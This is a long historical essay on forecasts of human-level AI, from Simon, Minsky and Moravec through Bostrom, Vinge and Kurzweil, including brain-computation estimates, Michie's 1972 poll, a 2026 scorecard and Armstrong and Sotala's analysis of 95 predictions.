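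Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Two historians, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made up the quotation. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, though nobody had demonstrated it to him. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's later memory of his own views may not be reliable either, but the three to eight years should not count as his forecast. The fifteen years attributed to Minsky's colleagues also rest on Darrach's reporting.

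### Moravec's analogy with evolution

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, expected "truly smart machines by 2010". He calculated that a typical computer of the time was a million times less powerful than a human brain, and that enough power would be available at great cost within a decade and cheaply by the end of the century. Later forecasters relied heavily on such calculations. Someone would still have to write the programs, and Moravec used evolution to estimate how long that would take.

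He wrote that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, a similar period to get from worms to the first dim vertebrates, and another 300 million years to get from those to us. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Each step took about thirty years, so by his reckoning one more would bring human-level machines in 2010.

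The predicted date depends on which machines one matches with which animals. Moravec in effect matched the programs of 1980 with early vertebrates. Someone less impressed by those programs might have chosen worms. The first step would then have taken sixty years, and two more steps of that length would lead to 2100. Moravec argued more convincingly that intelligence did not require a wildly improbable evolutionary leap, since octopuses, crows and whales all became fairly clever along separate lines of descent. This is evidence that thinking machines are possible, but it gives little indication of when they will arrive.

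Moravec wrote more plainly than the others about what would happen to people. He predicted that intelligent machines would threaten our existence, however benevolent they were, because they would occupy the same ecological niche and cost less to run. A country that refused to build them would lose out to countries that did. Our "intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" would inherit the universe, unless people joined them by having a surgeon replace their brains, piece by piece, with a computer simulation. He thought the human population could stay the same size while the machines multiplied and the total number of minds grew enormously.

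### Why draughts was a poor guide

Good and Moravec argued from evolution, while Simon and Minsky could extrapolate from working programs. Just before his 1967 forecast, Minsky listed machines that played games, learned to play them and handled abstract mathematics as "the beginnings". The results were impressive for their time. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that one program proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Arthur Samuel's draughts program occasionally beat champions.

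Many early researchers thought that whatever made someone good at chess would turn out to be the core of general intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, later remarked that nobody seems to have pointed out how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

Games and geometry are unusual because people can state the rules completely. A draughts program can list every legal move, and there is no doubt about who has won. For most of what people do, nobody can state the rules completely, so a programmer can't write them down. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) quotes two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, on how people pick out patterns. They wrote that the basis on which someone does this is often "unknown even to himself" and too complex to specify.

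Larger problems also have more possibilities to search. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider 10,000 sequences to look four steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve ahead. A method that works on a toy problem may therefore be useless on a realistic one. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called it the "first-step fallacy" when people ignored this and mistook a simple working program for the beginning of a truly intelligent machine.

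The later history of chess programs supports this criticism. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet several computer scientists that no computer would beat him within a decade. Moravec reports that Levy won the bet in August 1978, although the program won one game and drew another. Much of the program's strength came from running on a computer about ten times faster than those previously used for chess. Chess programs had improved a great deal, but Moravec wrote that computers were still at their worst in seeing, hearing, language and common sense.

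### The dissenters

Some people had doubted the forecasts from the start. At a discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that a computer can imitate a brain only if someone can describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. Two years later he wrote that machines cleverer than us were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture was almost completely false. Pierce was not persuaded, and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect.

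The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. His line that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", as quoted by RealClearBooks, describes the programs of his day and makes no claim about later ones. It is therefore a poor test of Dreyfus, though RealClearBooks treats it as an argument that fell flat as technology advanced. Muehlhauser, who expected to find the report unimpressive, concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus did often write that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods.

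In 1965, it would have been hard to know that Dreyfus, an outsider criticising the field, was a better guide than the early AI researchers who organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the optimistic forecast in the conference proposal should, by every reasonable measure, have been more reliable than his criticism, but it was wildly wrong. The paper adds that Dreyfus might have influenced the field for the better if he had been less hostile to the people in it.

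Governments also became less willing to fund the research. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no useful machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled funding for machine translation. On the basis of a 1973 report by James Lighthill, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. AI research continued, and one historian dates a boom from about 1975, but this was mostly in programs for narrow commercial tasks. Few experts still spoke of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect.

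By 1977 McCarthy was declining to name a date. He said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". He had probably been less cautious earlier. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

### Michie's poll

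A few famous forecasts can't show what ordinary researchers expected. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early publications in the field say nothing about timing, and the sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than the enthusiasts. The best evidence is a poll from 1972 that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

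| Time until human-level machines | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that almost everyone expected to wait more than 20 years, which seems to conflict with the first row unless most people in that row chose "20 years" itself. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* infers that there were only five possible answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

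So the typical respondent was much more cautious than Simon or Good. AI Impacts counts 63 respondents in the poll, while the main collection of such forecasts contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. But nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were, and it is unclear how they were chosen or whether Michie ran the poll himself.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Most of the specialists who replied expected such machines to be decades away, but only about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". These words are too vague to turn into a prior for the doomsday argument, and a takeover would not necessarily mean extinction.

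In June of that year, Michie and nine other men from the field and related industries met at Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. They decided it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research and put off any action until the technology was more advanced. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding. The poll gives some support to that charge, since about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years, soon enough for many of them to see the results.

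## How did later forecasters turn computer power into dates?

The first AI researchers mostly guessed their dates. From the 1970s, a few people tried to calculate them from the speed of computers, which was measurable and had been rising steadily for decades. They estimated how many operations per second (ops) the human brain performs, worked out when computers would reach that speed if they kept improving at the same rate, and added some time for writing the software.

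Once you have a figure for the brain, the middle step is arithmetic:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(brain's ops ÷ computer's ops)

The logarithm is the number of times computer speed has to double. If the brain is 1,000 times faster than today's computers, speed has to double about ten times. That takes ten years if speed doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years.

Forecasters usually took the doubling time from Moore's law, although Bostrom pointed out that the law's exact meaning is unclear. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Neither claim is about speed. Bostrom suggested using the name for growth in computing power per dollar, because engineers might find ways to make computers more powerful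 without making their parts smaller.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on eyesight, not on chess or mathematics. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that when researchers first attached cameras and arms to their computers, the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this to evolution, since our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and we are still not very good at it. He thought the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving around. Judging the brain by its performance at draughts would therefore greatly underestimate it.

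The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was convenient because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that it detects edges and movements at a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

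1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 ops

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 ops for the whole brain.

The last step is the least secure, because it assumes that every cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The journal also published criticisms of the paper, with Moravec's answers, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). One critic, Anders Sandberg, instead compared numbers of neurons. The retina has 10^8 and the brain between 10^11 and 10^12, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies that it is too large by that amount.

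Sandberg also made his own estimate. He divided the 3 × 10^10 cells of the cortex into groups of about 100 and rounded the result to 10^8 groups. If each group connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 signals a second per link the total is 10^16 ops. This total depends heavily on the rounding, because the 3 × 10^8 groups that his figures imply would have nine times as many links and give a total close to 10^17 ops.

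Moravec defended his use of volume. A large neuron uses about as much of an animal's resources as two neurons half its size, so he expected natural selection to favour computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He accepted that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of a good comparison. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may do an unusual amount of computing for its size, in which case his estimate of 10^14 is too high. But other parts of the brain, which don't have to be transparent, may have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

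Moravec also used chess to check his figure for the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 ops, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If the brain performed 10^17 ops, one could just as easily suppose that Kasparov's efficiency was one part in 30,000.

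### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his forecasts changed over thirty years. In 1974 he counted the brain's switching operations and got 10^12 ops. He thought an Apollo-scale project could reach this in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. Other researchers found his estimate "horribly pessimistic", since their own machines ran at 10^6 ops and many of them thought that was enough. For *Mind Children* (1988) he based his estimate on the retina instead, scaling it up by number of neurons, and for his next book, *Robot*, he scaled it up by volume.

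| When he made the estimate | Brain's ops | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | About 1984, with an Apollo-scale project |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | About 2000, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1980s | 10^13 | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Between the last two rows, Moravec's estimate of the brain's power rose tenfold and the price he assumed for the computer fell tenfold. These changes alone would have delayed the date by at least six years, but it hardly moved because he had also concluded that computers were improving faster. He estimated that their power had doubled every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s.

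The last of those rates would give a much earlier date than the one he published. In 1998, by Moravec's figures, an AI researcher typically had a computer of about 5 × 10^8 ops. Reaching 10^14 would take 17.6 doublings, which gives 2016 if computer power doubles every year, 2024 if it doubles every eighteen months and 2033 if it doubles every two years. His forecast of "before 2030" was more cautious, perhaps because he didn't expect the fastest rate to last.

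These are all dates for hardware. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec also forecast four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with robots that reason like humans arriving between 2030 and 2040. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* keeps the same decades and gives each generation a speed: 10^9 ops for robots like reptiles, 3 × 10^10 for mammals, 10^12 for primates and 3 × 10^13 for humans. Each generation is about thirty times faster than the one before. When he drew up the timetable, Moravec had in mind computers that double in speed every two years and so become 32 times faster in a decade. In effect, he matched an animal to each decade of the hardware trend and made no separate allowance for software.

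In 1978, Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010. By the time he wrote *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, up to forty years later, although his date for cheap hardware had stayed near 2030.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower estimate and got an upper one by counting signals between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal:

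10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Strictly, this is a number of bits per second, but he treated each bit as one operation. He wrote the result as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The formula then gives these dates:

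| Brain's ops | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom's own ranges are 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one. The upper range evidently comes from the unrounded figure. The 2008 date is a year too late, though he would have got it by starting from a round 10^12 ops. Neither difference matters much, because the two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand.

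These dates are for the best supercomputer, which AI researchers would probably not be allowed to use. Bostrom added up to ten years for researchers to get machines of the same power. That moves the latest date to 2034, near the end of the period given in his abstract, the "first third" of the century.

For the software, Bostrom proposed imitating the way the brain learns. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand enough about this in fifteen years, or by 2012. He didn't add those years to the wait for hardware, since the two kinds of research would go on at the same time and human-level machines would have to wait only for the slower one. Even on his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, researchers might not have the hardware until 2014 or later, so hardware causes the delay in most versions of his calculation. But in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a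 later reply to critics, he accepted that software seemed to be the harder problem.

Two of Bostrom's own points cast doubt on the hardware dates. He thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and his whole upper range of 2015 to 2024 lies outside that period. The lower estimate assumes that programmers can replace each group of 1,000 neurons with something much more efficient, but he conceded that they might learn how to do this only after building a whole artificial brain. In that case, the lower estimate can't help predict when the first such brain will be built.

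Bostrom (2000) gave a simpler version of the forecast in a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He kept the range of 10^14 to 10^17 ops, used a "conservative" doubling time of two years, and still concluded that the best supercomputer would reach the upper figure before 2019. He seems to have started from Blue Gene, a machine that IBM planned to finish around 2005 with a speed of over 10^15 ops. The same doubling time gives about 2026 if one starts from the fastest computer that existed then, which ran at 10^13 ops. For human-level machines themselves, he claimed only that one should take seriously the possibility of their arriving within fifty years.

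### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A critic had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working then.

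Vinge said he based the forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, but he did not calculate a date from it. He expected the software to need many false starts, so thinking machines would probably arrive only when computers were substantially more powerful than brains. His forecast would also be met by a person made superhumanly intelligent through a close connection to a computer, or through biology. He thought improving people in this way might well be easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, so someone who accepts his dates could still expect human-level machines later than 2030.

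The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the method. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 ops. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by 2019 and to match a thousand brains by 2029, which means ten doublings in ten years. He also expected a machine to pass a demanding form of Turing's test by 2029, so he allowed about a decade between cheap hardware and human-level intelligence.

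Kurzweil justified the steep curve with his "law of accelerating returns". People use each generation of technology to design the next, so he argued that progress speeds up and the doubling time gets shorter. Moravec's data on 150 computers built since 1900 fit this pattern, because computing power per dollar first took about twenty years to grow a thousandfold and later took about ten. Sandberg tried to fit the data to a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, and found that growth was faster than exponential but apparently slower than hyperbolic. Two reductions in the doubling time are fairly weak evidence for a law, especially as Moravec attributed part of the speed-up to competition in the computer industry after 1980.

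### Drexler, Minsky and the missing dates

The engineer Eric Drexler described another route in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected nanotechnology, which means building machines atom by atom, to produce computers far smaller and faster than silicon chips. Engineers could then copy the structure of a brain in this hardware without understanding how it thinks, and the copy might think a million times faster than the original. Drexler does not seem to have given a year. Vinge reported only that Drexler expected superhuman intelligence in the "near future".

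Bostrom described a later version of this idea, in which tiny machines take a frozen brain apart and record the position of every neuron and synapse. A computer then simulates the whole network. This appeals to forecasters because nobody has to discover how intelligence works. But they then have to guess when nanotechnology will arrive, which is no easier than guessing how long the software will take.

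In 1967, Minsky had expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) imagined using nanotechnology to copy a brain of a trillion parts. A million construction machines, each adding a thousand parts a second, would finish in about seventeen minutes. He thought such machines would become possible "in the decades to come" and that people would eventually replace their whole brains. He answered yes to the title's question, but gave no date for machines that match us.

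He had little reason to calculate a date from hardware, because he did not think speed was the main obstacle. Events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. He thought computers lacked the human ability to look at a problem another way when the first approach fails. He wrote that human thought has many ingredients and that every machine built so far was missing "dozens or hundreds of them". Nobody had listed these ingredients or measured how fast researchers were finding them, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

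Minsky also used a very different measure of what is in a brain, citing experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research in which people learned and later remembered no more than about 2 bits a second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, which is over 250,000 times as much. Estimates of the brain's capacity depend heavily on what one counts. Landauer tested only what people could recall or recognise, while a brain also stores whatever it needs for seeing and walking.

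### What an error about the brain costs

Estimates of the brain's speed range from Moravec's 10^12 ops in 1974 to the 2 × 10^19 ops that Bostrom added to his paper in 2005. That year the Blue Brain project began to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer running at about 2 × 10^13 ops, and Bostrom calculated what a whole brain would need at that level of detail. The 10^11 neurons in his original paper would give a figure ten times higher, so he was probably counting only part of the brain. He considered his figure an upper limit, because a simulation could presumably leave out most of the biological detail and still think.

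The gap between 10^12 and 2 × 10^19 is about 24 doublings, or 36 years if computers double in speed every eighteen months. The method's main attraction is that people can disagree about the brain's computing power by a factor of twenty million and still agree on the date to within a few decades.

Experts disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. The majority agreed with Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons were much more powerful than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude behind. Even that gap would close in about fifty years if computers kept doubling in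 speed every eighteen months.

Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if the high estimates of the brain's computing power were right, because chips were becoming so complex that people would need intelligent machines to help design them. On this view, a high estimate means that a few more doublings are needed and also makes it less likely that the doublings will continue, so human-level machines might never arrive.

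Moravec answered such doubts with the history of the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why progress would soon end. Progress sped up instead, because laboratories already had solutions that the industry had not yet needed. Similar articles appeared in 1996, and he expected them to be wrong for the same reason. This history is good reason to distrust any particular prediction that growth is about to end. But growth must stop eventually, as Bostrom also acknowledged, and a forecast becomes weaker the longer it relies on growth continuing.

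Fast hardware is also not strictly necessary. Vinge mentioned that a slower computer might run the same program and think more slowly, but he considered this far-fetched because researchers would need fast machines to develop the program.

### Time for software

Everyone who used the method accepted that a fast computer doesn't think unless someone programs it properly. Kurzweil, in a reply published by Edge, called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The forecasters differed over how much extra time to allow for programming, and why.

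Moravec allowed almost no extra time for software to catch up, because he thought slow hardware had held it back. Between 1960 and 1990, computer power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 10^6 operations per second, which he compared to an insect's brain. As computers became cheaper, funding fell and the number of researchers grew, so each researcher got a cheaper machine instead of a faster one. After 1990 their computers became faster, and programs soon began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Bostrom explained the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s in the same way, and concluded that they gave little reason to expect more.

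Hanson asked whose computers mattered for progress in AI. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would speed it up. If it depended on the best machine that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that nobody had a better one before 1990. Moravec replied that the field could never afford supercomputers. A few laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, but it was so hard to program that his own robot software ran only about twice as fast on it as on the computer on his desk.

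He then worked through Hanson's suggestion with a simple model. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers produce human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reach 10^14 ops. Ten researchers who spend the same budget mostly on computers could have it in year 14, if they can make all the necessary discoveries themselves. Moravec thought they couldn't, because the work requires a lot of trial and error, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". That seems right, but it weakens his forecast, because if progress also depends on how many people are trying things, computer speed alone doesn't determine the date. Hanson pointed out that the model still needed the number of trials required and the rate at which researchers could carry them out, neither of which anyone knew.

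Hanson also objected to Moravec's examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved along with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they knew speed was the limit there, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, when most of our intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous speed and knowledge. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power, but maintained that speed was what held them back at the time. His examples support this for seeing and hearing, but they are much weaker evidence about common sense or planning, for which he had no comparable record of progress.

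Kurzweil and Bostrom relied more on the brain as a model to copy. Bostrom argued that there might not be very much to copy, because the cortex seems to learn most of its skills rather than inherit them. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of a newborn ferret's brain, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual area of the brain to read Braille. Moravec added that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. The brain may therefore use only two or three basic learning rules and a fairly simple initial structure.

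This is a serious argument that the essential program is short, but a short program can still take a long time to find. Bostrom supported his fifteen-year estimate mainly by pointing to the field's progress over the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience hardly existed in 1982. He also doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, would work well for large ones. Engineers now use it to train the largest networks in existence, so the important discovery was different from the one he expected.

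Kurzweil tried to measure progress in software directly. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, since three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. That is a ten- or fifteenfold improvement, roughly what his doubling time implies. But by his account hardware was doubling in power every year, so over thirty years computers would become a billion times more powerful while programmers became 32 times more productive. A rate of productivity growth also can't give a date unless one knows how much work there is to do.

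The philosopher of science Jerry Ravetz and others objected that software gets worse as it gets bigger, because the errors in large programs cancel out the gains from faster computers. Bostrom replied that this applies mainly to programs in which people write out every rule. He argued that a machine modelled on the brain could tolerate errors, because the brain itself works quite reliably with very unreliable parts.

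Bostrom wrote that a system with a perfect copy of the brain's learning rules would begin with a toddler's ability to learn, and that people would have to teach it before it had the abilities of an adult. If it ran at the speed of a brain, this might take as long as it takes a child. Neither Bostrom nor Moravec included those years in his dates. Moravec did see that the training would be needed only once, because the makers could train one robot's program on a much larger computer and then copy it into all the others.

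In October 2005 Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, more than Moravec's figure, the lower estimate for the brain. He added that there had apparently been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. The early end of his hardware range was therefore a poor guide to when thinking machines would arrive. This didn't refute his forecast, because his upper estimate was still far off and AI researchers didn't have that computer.

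In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only meant to outline "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. A prior for the doomsday argument requires a probability, not just a date, but Bostrom didn't say whether he meant something closer to 45 per cent or 5 per cent.

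## How have the forecasts fared, and what dates are given now?

The first AI researchers' deadlines have all passed. Most of the dates that later forecasters calculated from computer power fall within the next fifteen years, so nobody can score them yet. The main forecasts stand as follows in October 2026:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine passes for human three times in ten after five minutes | 2000 | Missed |
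| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978 | Truly smart machines | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots that reason like humans | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
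| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence, at less than even odds | 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Language models met Turing's target about 25 years after his date, when they began to pass for human in five-minute conversations. Vinge gave two deadlines, and the earlier one, "within thirty years", passed in 2023. In Michie's 1972 poll, about 59 per cent of the answers were fifty years or less, so those dates have passed too.

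### Right about the hardware

Bostrom's hardware forecasts did well. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^14 ops between 2004 and 2008 and about 10^17 ops, his upper estimate for the brain, between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L and Summit passed those speeds in 2005 and 2018. Moravec was nearly right too. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer with 10^12 ops by about 2000, and the fastest one had passed that by the end of 1997.

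Kurzweil did worse, because he was forecasting the power of cheap computers. He thought $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second by 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed about 10^13 at ordinary precision, less than a thousandth of his figure.

None of these computers could think like a person when it reached the forecast speed. The forecasts were right that computers would keep getting faster, but that didn't test whether programs would soon make use of the speed. By Bostrom's lower estimate, the best computers have been fast enough for 21 years. Either the brain does more computing than that or the software has taken longer than he hoped, and we can't tell which from the record. The forecast based on his upper estimate doesn't run out until 2028, because he allowed ten years for researchers to get such machines.

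Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain why one half of such a forecast can succeed without the other. They distinguish insight from "grind", or progress that comes from steady work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove a famous conjecture, and they at least know what the conjecture is. An argument from computer speed treats AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that people who use it often don't show that no new insight is needed.

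### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also asked how good the predictions were as a group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched literature published since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent probability, or the median answer if the source reported several experts. Some forecasters had given a date only for a machine below human level or for a superintelligent one. He did not adjust those dates, because the two kinds were about equally common. The conversion also required judgement, since "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

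The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. They also tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the expert predictions were indistinguishable from the non-expert ones and from those that had already failed.

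Armstrong and Sotala found only weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict the machine about twenty years ahead, and two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside that range. If forecasters do tend to, a cynical explanation is that they get credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another cynical theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict the machine will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

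Research on expert judgement, which Armstrong and Sotala review, gives a better reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well at tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, that they repeat often and where they soon learn whether they were right. The first thinking machine can arrive only once, and someone who forecasts it may never learn whether they were right.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Eight columns record how people arrived at their dates, and one of these is headed "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions have that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for his date could therefore be counted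 as an amateur, while someone who merely relied on experts could be counted as an expert.

Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appear in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, is among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong produced new figures with people sorted by what they actually worked on. "AGI researchers" here are those trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the breadth of a human mind:

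| Group | Put the machine 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the joke about twenty years fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than the rest of the field. Armstrong still thought that every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years away over others, though his data were very sparse.

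This shows only that the original evidence against experts was faulty, not that experts are accurate. People presumably go into AGI research partly because they think it will succeed soon, so their optimism may have led them to become experts rather than come from their expertise.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers then cleaned up the collection. They removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general intelligence. They also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates was still 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for the 13 from AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 from other AI researchers. Age had almost no connection with how long people expected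 to wait, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

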